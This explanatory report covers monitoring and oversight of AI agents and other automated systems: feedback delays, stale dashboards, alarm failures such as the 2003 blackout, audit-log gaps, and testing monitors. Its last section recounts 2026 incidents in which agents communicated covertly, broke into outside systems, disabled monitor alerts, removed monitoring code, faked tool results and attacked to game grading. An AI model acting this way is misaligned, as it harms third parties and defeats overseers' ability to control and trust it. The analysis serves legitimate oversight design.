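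Waymo (2026) reported in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission that some traffic signals were dark by noon, without notable trouble for its cars. Requests rose far above their usual level at about 5 p.m., and the company suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars spent time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. In over 96% of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself, and in the rest, people had to move the car. The count includes stops for ordinary traffic, so it overstates the number caused by unanswered requests.

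*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) gives the city's account. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and spent 156 minutes on those calls, mostly on hold. The average call lasted five minutes, but one lasted 53. A stopped car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Reports of problem cars peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., after the suspension, probably because refusing new rides does not clear the cars already in the street. The agency warns that its records cannot fully separate the cars' effects from those of the power cut.

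Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars. The queueing calculation supports his view. The formula for W assumes independent arrivals, but a power cut makes hundreds of cars request the same help at once. In February 2026 Waymo had about 70 remote assistants on duty for 3,000 cars. To use invented rates, if each car needed one minute of help an hour, the fleet would keep 50 assistants busy. If 829 of the cars needed ten minutes an hour instead, it would need about 174. A team that is large enough on an ordinary day can therefore fall far behind when only part of the fleet has trouble.

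The hotline was the city's way to get around the slow requests, but Waymo said at a city hearing that the surge had delayed both, according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority. An organisation that relies on a second channel for emergencies should check that the same event cannot overload both channels.

Waymo has since added an internal alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals, which might have given it some warning before the backlog grew. Staff can also now mark a whole region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces the number of requests. This is a sensible way to shorten the queue, but it also means that people check fewer crossings, and Waymo has not said how it weighed the shorter queue against the reduced checking.

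The connection adds further delay. Senator Markey's office, which investigated seven US operators in 2026, found that the lag between vehicles and remote staff varied by company, and that each company apparently decided for itself how much lag was unsafe.

### Outcomes that arrive months later

For some errors, the longest delay comes before any stage in the budget, because the error is not yet observable. A bank cannot know on the day it grants a loan whether the borrower will repay. Rao and colleagues quote earlier research that found that true outcomes for deployed systems are "often delayed, costly, or entirely unavailable".

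For example, a bank might use a credit model that decides on 1,000 loans a month, 4% of which default within 90 days. On day 0 the model gets worse, and the default rate for new loans rises to 6%. The bank tracks the default rate over the most recent 30 days of loans whose 90-day outcomes are known.

| Day | Loans in the latest window | Default rate shown |
|---|---|---|
| 0–90 | All from before the change | 4% |
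| 105 | Half from before, half from after | 5% |
| 120 | All from after the change | 6% |

With 1,000 loans, chance alone typically moves the rate by about 0.6 percentage points, so the 5% on day 105 is only weak evidence of a problem. The full window on day 120 is much stronger evidence, but by then the bank has granted 4,000 loans with the worse model and can expect about 80 extra defaults. A shorter window would show the change sooner but less reliably, and no window can show it before day 90.

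A bank can make matters worse by counting every loan that has not yet defaulted as a good one. The newest loans have had the least time to default, so the latest month tends to look best. The bank should instead add each month's loans to the chart only when they reach a fixed age.

### Estimating performance sooner

Several methods estimate how well a model is doing before the outcomes arrive. Each one replaces the missing outcomes with an assumption.

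One uses the model's own scores. Suppose the model gives three approved borrowers default probabilities of 2%, 10% and 30%. If the scores are well calibrated, the expected share who repay is

(0.98 + 0.90 + 0.70) / 3 = 0.86

The bank can compute this on the day of the decision, and the estimate changes if riskier people begin to apply. But it depends on the calibration staying right, and the bank most needs a warning when it doesn't. If higher interest rates double each borrower's true risk, the expected share falls to (0.96 + 0.80 + 0.40) / 3 = 0.72, while the method still gives 0.86.

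Reweighting uses old outcomes instead. If 3% of salaried borrowers and 9% of self-employed ones defaulted in the past, and the self-employed share of new loans rises from 20% to 50%, the expected default rate rises from 4.2% to 6%. The method assumes that people in each group still behave as they did before, and it doesn't work for a group the bank has never lent to.

The bank can also look for an event that tends to precede default, such as a missed first payment. If that event shows up within 30 days, a full 30-day window is ready on day 60 instead of day 120. This method assumes that missed payments still predict default as they used to, which would stop being true if the bank let new borrowers skip their first payment. It is probably the most useful of the three methods, because the bank at least observes the new borrowers instead of inferring their behaviour from people who borrowed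 earlier.

Hospitals can check their software's recent results sooner than lenders can, because nobody can tell from a new loan whether the borrower will repay it. A senior radiologist can reread 100 of this week's head scans and get a reasonable estimate of the software's error rate within days, though this takes the radiologist's time and assumes that the second reading is right.

### Old data that looks current

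Overseers can allow for a delay they know about, but they have no reason to allow for one when the data is stale, meaning old data that a display presents as current. Suppose the bank's feed breaks at 10:05, when no sanctions matches are waiting for review. At 10:52 the dashboard still shows a green zero, even if the page refreshed a second ago.

The display should therefore show the age of its newest event, such as "data to 10:05, 47 minutes old", rather than the time of the last refresh. When the age passes a set limit, the number should disappear or turn grey, because people who are used to a green zero will not read a small timestamp beside it. "No data" also needs to look different from "none found". On a quiet feed, the newest event may be old only because nothing has happened, so the age should be measured from the last regular "still running" message.

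The right limit on a reading's age depends on how fast the measured quantity can change. If an insulin user's glucose is falling by 2 mg/dL a minute and a 15-minute-old reading shows 100, the true value is now about 70, the usual threshold for low blood sugar. During a stable night, the same reading would still be close to the true value. A display could show this by widening the range of possible values as the reading ages.

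Combining sources is harder because each has its own delay. Rao and colleagues cite research on large systems of agents in which communication delays make it impossible to record every agent's state at the same instant. The bank's trace may show an account opening before the matching entry arrives from the account system's log. An officer who compares the two then might conclude that the agent reported something it never did.

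Any check for missing records therefore has to wait for late ones. With delays like those Cox measured, a check that waited ten minutes would wrongly report fewer than one event in 3,000 as missing. At 100,000 events a day, that could still produce up to 33 false reports daily, so the check should run again later before it alerts anyone. A display that joins several sources should show the age of the oldest, or at least the age of each.

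### Corrections that overshoot

An overseer who gets late feedback on a correction may correct the same error twice.

Suppose a bank's monitor flags 140 files a day, but staff can review only 100. Starting on day 3, an officer adjusts the threshold each morning to close the gap between the number on the dashboard and 100, but the dashboard shows the count from two days earlier.

| Files flagged on day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
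|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correcting the whole gap | 140 | 140 | 100 | 60 | 60 | 100 | 140 | 140 |
| Correcting a quarter of the gap | 140 | 140 | 130 | 120 | 113 | 108 | 104 | 103 |

The first correction works at once, but on day 4 the officer still sees 140 and corrects again. The count then swings between 60 and 140 as long as the officer follows the rule. On the low days, the monitor misses harmful files that the staff had time to review. If the dashboard showed yesterday's count, the same rule would bring the count to 100 on the first try and keep it there.

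Smaller corrections avoid the swing but take about a week. It is quicker to make the full correction once and then leave the threshold alone until data from after the change arrive. Credit teams have to wait longer because their data take months. A bank that tightens its lending rules every month in response to 90-day defaults will tighten them at least three times before it sees any result of the first change.

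Workshop participants quoted by Rao and colleagues asked how a tighter loop between monitoring and intervention affects the monitoring of drift. One difficulty is that each intervention changes the data. If the bank raises its threshold and defaults fall, the cause may be the new threshold or an improving economy. Logging the time of every change, and marking it on the chart at the point where its effects could first appear, at least keeps the officer from crediting the change with results that came before that point.

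### Checking before or after an action

The agent in the budget changes 650 records because the bank checks its work afterwards. Checking each change first would prevent the damage that the check can catch, but the agent would have to wait. A 20-second check before every two-second action would make it 11 times slower. Human approval of every action is impractical because the agent takes 1,800 actions an hour, which would require 150 reviewers each doing 12 reviews an hour.

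Whether a check is worth waiting for depends mainly on how much of the damage the bank could undo later. If the check catches the same share of bad actions either way, checking first pays when

cost of the wait per action < p × h × (1 − r) × L

where p is the share of actions that are bad, h the share of those that the check catches, L the loss from a bad action, and r the share of the loss that the bank can recover after a late catch. The figures below are invented.

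| Action | p | h | L | r | Worth waiting for if the wait costs less than |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open an account | 0.1% | 90% | €50,000 | 20% | €36 |
| Change a phone number | 1% | 90% | €200 | 99% | €0.02 |

The bank should check before it opens an account but after it changes a phone number, even though errors are ten times as common in phone number changes. Delay affects r, the share of the loss that the bank can recover. If a faster monitor let the bank freeze a bad account before money moved and recover 95% of the loss, the figure for opening an account would fall from €36 to €2.25. Reducing delay can therefore make it reasonable to check afterwards in cases where the bank now has to check first.

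A middle course is to let the agent act but hold back the effect. The bank's email system could keep each message for an hour before sending it, or a new account could start with a transfer limit of zero. The agent carries on with other work while the officer can still cancel.

| | Check before the action | Hold back the effect | Check after the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for the agent | The full length of the check | None, but the client waits | None |
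| Harm before anyone can step in | None from the actions the check catches | None if the review finishes in time | Whatever happens during the delay |
| Number of checks | One for every action of that kind | One for every action of that kind | The bank can check a sample |
| If reviewers fall behind | Work stops | Some effects go through unreviewed | Harm continues for longer |

The bank should base the length of the hold on the slow cases. A hold of 25 minutes covers the budget's average of 21.6 minutes, but the night-time alert takes 112 minutes. The bank also has to choose what happens if the hold runs out before anyone has looked. It can extend the hold, since a review is usually worth a late email. Waymo's cars also kept waiting when nobody answered. That is a cautious choice for one car at a junction, but on 20 December some of the cars were waiting in front of emergency vehicles.

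## Missing and wrong data, and how to test for it

An empty alert queue can mean either that nothing is wrong or that the monitor has stopped working. Which is more likely depends partly on how often alerts normally arrive. If the bank's monitor usually raises four an hour at random, the chance of a full hour without one is e^−4, or about 2%, so the officer has good reason to suspect a fault. If it usually raises one a week, 87% of days pass without an alert even when it is working. A monitor for rare, serious harm can therefore be broken for a long time before anyone notices.

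### The 2003 blackout

In the clearest documented case, the alarm software at FirstEnergy, an Ohio power company, stopped without warning on 14 August 2003. The blackout later that day hit some 50 million customers in the United States and Ontario, eWeek reported. The times below come from the official investigation by the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force, *August 14th Blackout*.

| Time | What happened | What reached the control room |
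|---|---|---|
| 14:14 | The last valid alarm arrived, and the software stalled soon after | No warning of the stall |
| 14:27 | A major line touched a tree, cut out and came back | A call from the neighbouring company, AEP, at 14:32 |
| 14:41 | The server running the alarms failed and a backup took over | Nothing; an automatic page went to IT staff |
| 14:54 | The backup failed | Nothing; IT staff got another page |
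| 15:05 | The first of three major lines failed for good | No alarm |
| 15:08 | IT staff restarted the main server, but the alarms stayed frozen | No word from IT staff |
| 15:32 | The second line failed | No alarm |
| 15:41 | The third line failed | A call from AEP at 15:45 |
| 15:42 | An operator told IT staff that nothing seemed to be updating | First evidence that an operator had recognised the fault |
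| 16:06 | The loss of another line started the cascade | |

The alarm program had stalled while processing a single event, and new data piled up behind it until its buffers overflowed. The backup server took over the program in its stalled state and failed 13 minutes later. But the rest of the system generally kept collecting correct data and sending it to other companies. FirstEnergy's operators could have checked the lines on their own screens if they had known they needed to, but the company had no alarm for a failure of the alarm system itself.

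The operators received correct information by telephone. When AEP called again at 15:19 about the line that had cut out, a FirstEnergy operator said he had no alarms and so saw no problem. A minute later, AEP decided to treat its own correct reading as a "fluke".

The regional coordinator, MISO, had a separate tool that could have warned of overloads. At about midday, an analyst switched off its automatic runs to fix a fault. He fixed it but forgot to switch the runs back on before going to lunch. Staff discovered this at about 14:40, but the tool then failed for another reason and was not fully back in service until two minutes before the cascade.

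It is unclear whether anyone at FirstEnergy noticed the alarm failure sooner. One operator's log has an entry for 14:14 about the loss of alarms, but the investigators could not tell whether he wrote it then or added it later. A log that recorded when each entry was made would have shown which.

The task force's modelling indicates that cutting off some customers around Cleveland and Akron before 15:41 would have prevented the line loss that started the cascade. NERC, which sets reliability standards for North American grids, blames the decisions and inaction of the organisations involved in *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), so the software was not the root cause. All three lines failed because they touched trees that FirstEnergy had let grow too tall. Because the alarms were silent, FirstEnergy's operators lost most of the time they had to respond.

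### How data goes missing or wrong

**Full buffers.** Buffers overflow and lose records when the program that reads them stalls, as at FirstEnergy, or when records arrive faster than it can handle. Losses of the second kind are concentrated in the busiest minutes, which are often the ones an investigator needs. A program that drops records should at least count them and report the count by another route.

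**Activity outside the recorded path.** Kubo's *We Couldn't Reconstruct What an AI Agent Did to Our Kubernetes API* (2026) describes a case at a company that runs agents on Kubernetes, software that manages programs across many servers. When something went wrong, the team could not tell from the audit log alone who had done what, or why. They traced the gap to the log's settings.

**Changed formats.** If an update makes a glucose sensor report in mmol/L instead of mg/dL, a normal reading of 100 becomes 5.6. An alarm for readings below 70 sounds immediately, and someone investigates. But an alarm for readings above 180 will no longer sound, even when glucose is too high, so the fault can go unnoticed.

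**Failed sensors.** A broken sensor may keep sending its last value. While FirstEnergy's servers were down, the pens on the control room's paper charts kept drawing flat lines at the last valid measurement, and the task force found no sign that anyone noticed. Software can flag a value that stops varying, but this check will miss a glucose sensor that reads 20% too high, because its readings still vary within a plausible range. Finding that error takes a second measurement, such as a finger-prick test.

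**Shared dependencies.** Suppose two monitors are each down 1% of the time. If their failures are independent, both are down 0.01% of the time, or about 53 minutes a year. If both also need a network that is down 0.5% of the time, the bank has no monitoring for at least 44 hours a year. Shared power supplies and credentials cause the same problem. If a monitor logs in with the agent's credentials, an officer who revokes them to stop the agent also cuts off the monitor he needs to confirm that the agent has stopped.

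### An AI product with gaps in its log

In July 2025, Zack Korman of the security company Pistachio noticed that Microsoft 365 Copilot sometimes opened a file and returned information from it without the audit log showing the access. He was using the log to test a product of his own. Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won't Tell You* says that this could happen by chance. An employee could also read files through Copilot without the log recording which ones.

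*Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (Office 365 IT Pros, 2025) says the gap was in the contents of the log entries, and heise online's *AI assistant* also describes an empty entry rather than a missing one. If they are right, an auditor who checked that every Copilot conversation had an entry would have found nothing wrong. The auditor also could not have compared the Copilot entry with a record of the user opening the file, because the log by design does not record Copilot's access that way.

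Microsoft rated the flaw "important" and fixed it on 17 August 2025, but reportedly chose not to notify customers, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1218*. Korman concludes that the logs of organisations that used Copilot before the fix are probably wrong. He shows that the gap was easy to trigger but has no count of the affected entries. Without notice from Microsoft, a customer investigating a leak from that summer could easily assume the log was complete.

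### What an alert rule does with a gap

Engineers must decide what an alert rule should do when data is missing. Suppose the bank's monitor reports the number of unreviewed sanctions matches every five minutes, and an alarm goes off after three high readings in a row. The bank uses CloudWatch, Amazon's monitoring service, which looks back over the last five readings if some are missing. Amazon's *Configuring how CloudWatch alarms treat missing data* gives four options for handling missing readings, and the same gap can produce a different result under each.

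| Last five readings, oldest first | `missing` (default) | `ignore` | `breaching` | `notBreaching` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five missing | Insufficient data | Keeps its last state | Alarm | OK |
| Two missing, one high, two missing | Alarm | Keeps its last state | Alarm | OK |
| One normal, four missing | OK | OK | OK | OK |

In the last row, `breaching` triggers an alarm at the next check if the data is still missing, because the only normal reading will have dropped out of the window by then.

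With `notBreaching`, a feed that has stopped looks healthy until it resumes. It is still the sensible option for a metric that reports only when an error occurs, because otherwise every error-free hour would set off the alarm. AWS re:Post's *Understanding CloudWatch Alarm Evaluation* recommends `breaching` for regular health checks, where missing data indicates a problem. The bank can use `notBreaching` for its error count and `breaching` for a separate signal that the error counter is still running.

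The default is safer than `notBreaching`, but "insufficient data" alerts a person only if someone has set up a notification for it. In Gruntwork's *Why is the default behavior of embedded service module cloudwatch alarms*, a customer describes a brief outage that raised no alarms and asks why the software does not treat missing data as a problem.

None of the four options helps when a single CloudWatch alarm covers many series of data, such as one for each of the bank's 40 agents, and one series disappears. CloudWatch moves that series to OK whatever the setting, and carries out any action the engineers have attached to a return to OK. The team might therefore get a message that agent 17 has recovered when it has stopped reporting. The alarm's details include a note that no data came back, but the team may not read it.

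### Heartbeats, sequence numbers and second records

Engineers call the regular "still running" messages heartbeats, and use a separate program called a watchdog to raise an alert when the messages stop. NERC's *TOP-010-1(i)* now requires grid operators to have a similar monitor that notifies them when their alarm processor fails. The *Technical Rationale for Reliability Standard TOP-010-1(i)* (2020) adds that a stalled alarm processor must not cause the monitor to fail too.

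The watchdog needs to tolerate some lost messages. With one heartbeat a minute and 1% of them lost at random, alerting on every missed heartbeat would produce about 14 false alarms a day. Alerting only after three misses in a row would reduce that to about one false alarm every two years and delay detection by only two minutes. Real losses often come in clusters, so the bank should expect somewhat more false alarms than that.

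A heartbeat shows only that the part sending it works. FirstEnergy's restart at 15:08 passed its startup checks because the expected processes were running, although the alarm process was doing nothing useful. A better heartbeat is an artificial record inserted at the start of the path that must come out at the end as an alert, though this tests the path only for records of the same type.

Sequence numbers reveal individual losses. If the application numbers its records and the monitor receives 501, 502 and 505, two are missing. If the feed stops after 505, however, later losses leave no gap in the sequence. The heartbeat can solve this by carrying the latest number issued. If that number is 510, five more records are missing or late. As in an audit log, the numbers do not reveal an action that the application never recorded.

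Reconciliation, such as checking the bank's trace against the sanctions service's bill, can find such actions, but the bank should match individual searches, not just totals. If the trace omits 20 searches and lists 20 others twice, the totals will still agree. The records should also come from separate sources, because a dashboard and a monthly report built from the same faulty feed will match despite the fault.

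When the records differ, the comparison does not show which is right. FirstEnergy and AEP in effect compared their records by telephone at 14:32 and found the discrepancy, but the operators on both sides ended up trusting the wrong record. The bank therefore needs a rule for handling mismatches, such as pausing the affected accounts until someone has checked the original source.

### Planted cases and broken feeds

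The bank can test a monitor by giving it a case with a known answer. For example, it might submit an application from an invented company whose owner is on a test sanctions list, and check that the officer gets an alert. The account system must recognise the company as a test and block any real account or payment.

Sending a test through the live agent checks the agent and the monitor together, and the result is harder to interpret because the agent's behaviour varies between runs. Rao and colleagues also note that some models have detected that they were being evaluated, so they may behave differently in tests. The bank can test the monitor alone by replaying the record of a past harmful session into it, which gives the monitor the same evidence every time.

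Planted cases test how the tools handle bad behaviour. Engineers also need to break the data feeds on purpose and check what the overseer receives.

| What engineers do | What should happen |
|---|---|
| Cut the feed | The display shows "no data", and the watchdog alerts someone |
| Freeze one measurement | Software flags the lack of variation |
| Rename a field | The monitor reports records it cannot read, not a count of zero |
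| Send records faster than the queue can take them | A count of dropped records appears |
| Stall the alert program but leave its server running | The watchdog still alerts someone |
| Revoke the agent's credentials | The monitor keeps receiving data |

The fifth test recreates FirstEnergy's failure. Engineers should run such tests on a copy of the system where possible, because a real problem could go unseen while the live feed is off. But some faults appear only in the live system, such as those caused by a firewall rule that the copy lacks. If engineers test the live system, someone has to watch the agent by other means until the feed returns.

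People can leave a monitor switched off after testing or repairing it, as happened at MISO. Planting a test case once the work is done is a quick way to check that the monitor is back on.

### Drills and the human part

A drill measures the time from a planted event until an independent source confirms that the agent has stopped. It can uncover problems that no software test would find, such as an outdated phone number or an officer without permission to press the stop button. Some drills should be held at night and without notice, because responses will probably be slowest then.

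A drill might reveal problems like those in FirstEnergy's emergency plan. The company had designed the plan for energy shortages and could cut off few customers remotely, so much of the plan depended on calling out staff to operate switches. Even if the alarms had worked, the operators might have struggled to cut enough load in time.

The bank cannot tell from a handful of drills how long the slowest cases take. If 29 drills in a row finish within 25 minutes, it can be 95% confident that at least 90% of similar cases would too. To make the same claim for 99% of cases, it would need 299 drills in a row to finish within that time.

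Airports can test screeners' attention during ordinary work with threat image projection, which inserts a stored image of a weapon or bomb into the X-ray image of a real bag. The machine then shows the screener whether he caught it. This gives the airport a hit rate, which it could not get from real bombs because they are far too rare.

Planted images may also improve detection, because people miss more targets when targets are rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had volunteers look for tools among pictures of other objects. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the displays contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Wolfe and colleagues' follow-up, *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks* (2007), found that rare targets made people readier to answer "no" but no worse at telling targets from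 other objects. Short practice periods with frequent targets and feedback helped them resist this tendency when targets became rare again. These laboratory results support the idea behind threat image projection, but they do not measure how many more real weapons screeners catch with it at a checkpoint.

The images also test only one step of screening. In 2015, ABC News reported that undercover testers had carried mock explosives or banned weapons past US airport checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts. Those attempts also tested body scanners and hand searches, which projected images don't test.

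A bank could do something similar by adding old harmful sessions to its reviewers' queue and telling them afterwards how they did. The test cases need to look like real ones, or reviewers will learn to spot them. They also take up reviewers' time. In the earlier queue example, adding 1.5 test cases an hour to a reviewer's 10 alerts would raise the average time from alert to finished review from 30 minutes to two hours.

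### What 60 perfect tests prove

Suppose a monitor catches all 60 planted cases. If its true miss rate is p and the tests are independent, the chance of that result is (1 − p)^60. The highest miss rate still compatible with it at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)^60 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 0.049

The monitor could therefore still miss about 5% of such cases. When a monitor catches every test case, dividing 3 by the number of tests gives nearly the same figure.

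| Tests | Misses | Miss rate could be as high as |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0 | 4.9% |
| 60 | 1 | 7.7% |
| 300 | 0 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0 | 0.1% |

Testing a monitor on 60 versions of one forged application, with only the name changed, is closer to running one test than 60, because a monitor that catches one will probably catch them all. The result also applies only to cases like those tested. If all 60 were forged applications, the bank still doesn't know whether the monitor would catch an agent that splits an access token to get past a scanner. The bank can widen the range by adding every real failure it discovers, but its tests will still omit the kinds of failure that nobody has noticed.

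### Why compliance is hard to test

Regulators face the same limits when they decide whether a company's oversight is good enough. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two ways of testing for the human oversight that Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires.

An auditor can use a checklist, with items such as "there is a stop button" or "the overseer has received adequate training". This is cheap, but a company can tick every item even if its overseers don't catch errors. The list also has no obvious end, since it could specify the overseers' skills, the length of their shifts and much else.

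The alternative is to have overseers monitor the system for a set time and count how many errors they detect and correctly override. This measures what the law is meant to achieve, but it requires specialists in experiments with people, and often several studies. The results also may not transfer to other settings. A test with radiologists in one hospital is weak evidence of how loan officers would perform, and a software update or a change of staff may make it out of date.

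Some requirements have no agreed right answer to test against. Fairness has several definitions that a system cannot satisfy all at once, so an overseer who makes an output fairer by one definition may make it less fair by another. Under Article 14, overseers should also remain aware of automation bias, but it is hard to define how much awareness is enough. Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, and a company could justify its choice afterwards as the best available. Small companies may avoid using AI because they cannot tell whether they comply.

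Their paper is a position paper and does not test either method. They suggest combining the two, for example by requiring an experiment when the checklist leaves doubt. That could miss the worst cases, because a bad arrangement can pass the checklist without raising doubt. Gaube and colleagues warn of oversight that creates an illusion of control by giving people responsibility without the power to prevent harm. A checklist that confirms someone holds the job could help create that illusion.

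An easier improvement would be to ask for test results in the checklist. The auditor could ask when someone last used the stop button in a drill, how long the agent took to stop and which independent record confirmed that it stopped, instead of asking whether the button exists.

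## What the tools showed in the agent incidents of 2026

In 2026, AI agents broke into other organisations' systems and weakened their own monitoring. The published accounts give some evidence of how oversight tools perform in real incidents, rather than in audits or tests with planted cases. Most of the detailed evidence concerns OpenAI's agents.

### Detection and disclosure

The table separates detection (when an organisation first learned of an event) from disclosure (when the public learned of it). The Hugging Face attack has two rows because the victim and OpenAI noticed it at different times.

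| Incident | Event | Detection | Delay | Who or what noticed | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face attack: detection by the victim | 11–13 July | By 13 July | About 2 days at most | Hugging Face | 16 July |
| Hugging Face attack: detection by OpenAI | 11–13 July | 20 July | 9 days from the start | A security alert about other activity, then matching credentials | 21 July |
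| Medicare statistics portal | 19 June (18 June UTC) | By 12 August | Up to 54 days | OpenAI's review of old runs | 24 September |
| Agent reaches the internet from an isolated training environment | September | September | 15 minutes | OpenAI's monitors | September |
| Agent switches off a monitor's alerts | 3 October | 3 October | Under a day | OpenAI; how is unclear | 20 October |
| Agent removes monitoring code | 6 October | 6 October | Under a day | OpenAI; how is unclear | 20 October |

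Two other incidents are harder to compare because the reported times don't show how long detection took. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations in tests dating back to April, Anadolu Agency reported. Those dates give the time to disclosure, which may be longer than the time to detection. The internal Meta agent that Srikumar and Nguyen describe exposed data for two hours in March, but someone may have noticed within minutes and spent the rest of the time closing the leak.

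The table covers only published incidents, so its delays are not an average for all agent incidents. Companies have little reason to publish a problem that a monitor stopped within minutes, and they cannot publish one they never found. Suppose a company has 100 incidents, catches 90 within 15 minutes, finds eight after a month and misses two. If it discloses only the eight, outsiders see an average delay of a month, although the company caught most incidents within 15 minutes. If it had missed 60 instead of two and disclosed the same eight, the published average would still be a month.

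### Where the time went in the Medicare case

In June, OpenAI had an agent research medical spending for an internal test. The agent broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* draws on emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament in November, which show when each stage happened.

| Stage | Time |
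|---|---|
| From the break-in to OpenAI's internal record of it | Up to 54 days |
| From that record to an email to the Australian agency | About 29 days |
| From the email to the first person who read it | 35.5 hours |
| From that reading to taking the portal offline | About 4 days |

OpenAI found the break-in by reviewing billions of past training and evaluation runs, so the evidence had existed since June but nobody had looked at it. OpenAI attributed the gap between discovery and notification to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. It then emailed the agency at 2.42 a.m., using an address meant for tip-offs from the public. The agency's security team found the message 35 hours later, on the following afternoon, in a daily sweep of the inbox. A telephone call could have avoided most of that delay, but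 not the 29 days before the email.

The portal's operators had not noticed the break-in either. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an investigation would examine why government systems failed to detect it. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records. The agency could review its own logs to check whether the agent had done more than OpenAI reported.

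### The warnings before the Hugging Face attack

Hugging Face is a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. The agents that attacked it were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well they can exploit software flaws, with some safeguards off so that OpenAI could measure their full ability. They were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but they left each other notes on an internal server that supplied them with software, and eventually reached the internet.

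OpenAI's technical report of 26 August describes four occasions on which people or tools noticed something.

| Date | Signal | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using the notes, and cases of forbidden internet access | In early July, the leaders responsible for incident response still did not know about the notes or see their significance |
| 27 June | A security tool flagged scanning of the internal network | Responders traced it to the test and found the notes; on-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
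| 5 July | An alert followed a crash of the software server | Responders found that agents had gained administrator control, and took the server offline; cyber tests resumed on 7 July |
| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual account activity | Responders began stopping the runs five and a half hours later |

The tools worked on 27 June, two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face began. Responders knew which test was causing the scanning and that agents were using the server to communicate, but they let the run continue. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some of them could have triggered an earlier response.

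The tools that raised the alarm monitored networks, accounts and whether a server was running. OpenAI also had transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning, but no monitor was checking them in real time. It had a chain-of-thought monitor for its staff's coding agents, but its misalignment monitors were not active in these tests, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026), a Spanish-language news report.

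When OpenAI searched old reasoning texts after the attack, it found that agents had probed their surroundings increasingly often during one of the training runs behind the main model involved. Only systemic oversight across many runs could have shown that trend. OpenAI also found that 93% of the tasks discussed in the notes came from the 22% of test tasks that no model had ever solved. A list of the unsolved tasks would have been a good guide to which runs to watch.

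The alert on 19 July came six days after the attack had ended and concerned new activity inside OpenAI. While responders investigated, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of the security tool that had raised the alert. The response took more than five hours, compared with the 15 minutes in the bank's delay budget.

OpenAI linked its agents to the attack on Hugging Face only by comparing records with the company, because neither side's records were enough on their own to identify the attacker. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the attack had affected its data. Three days later, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials while responding to the attack. It had also found OpenAI's server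 name during its investigation.

### What investigators could reconstruct

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, sent three researchers to OpenAI for a total of six days. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes two main sources. One was a copy of the agents' notes, with more than 70,000 messages and files. The other was a set of about 1,300 transcripts with the full chain of thought, many of them millions of tokens long.

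The investigators traced messages to the agents that wrote and read them, and found that about 1,200 agents had communicated and about 700 had joined the attack. When the attack began, 533 agents had been using the notes for at least four hours, and more than 90% of them soon took part.

The chain of thought also gave the investigators evidence of motive. Many agents had an impossible task but still wanted a passing score. They believed the scoring system would read their transcripts to check how they had got the answer, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that system worked. OpenAI ran no such check. An action log would have shown the attack but not the false belief behind it. OpenAI's own report emphasizes the search for solutions to the tasks more, so the two accounts differ somewhat on why the agents did it, even with the reasoning available.

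The first 285 or so transcripts would have given a distorted picture of what share of agents attacked, because OpenAI had chosen them by searching for signs of intrusion. It later supplied 1,196 transcripts that it had selected by whether the agent used the notes. To test how complete the collection was, Wijk and colleagues picked 100 messages at random and looked for the action that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts wrote well over 95% of the messages, and that the transcripts covered slightly over 90% of all agent activity involving the notes.

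Several things remained uncertain:

- **Time.** The transcripts gave approximate start and end times but none for individual actions. The investigators estimated these and checked their method against exact times for 20 tool calls.
- **Lost activity.** Resets of the agents' working environments had erased parts of many transcripts, and some transcripts appeared to end early. Nobody could explain to the investigators why a large share of the agents stopped at once early on 12 July.
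- **Changes to the notes.** OpenAI copied the notes on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator access to the system that held them. Wijk and colleagues think it unlikely that agents altered the notes materially, but cannot rule it out.
- **False tool results.** About 7% of the transcripts contained tool calls that agents had faked. All the cases the investigators found were small and obvious tests, but a more careful forgery would be harder to find.

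OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate tool-call records affected the logs its graders and monitors see. Wijk and colleagues, however, report altered outputs in the transcripts they received. These reports may concern different runs or different copies of the record. Either way, an investigator needs a second record from outside the agent's environment to check tool outputs. The agents showed little sign of trying to falsify their reasoning, so the reasoning text was probably the more trustworthy part of the transcript in this case.

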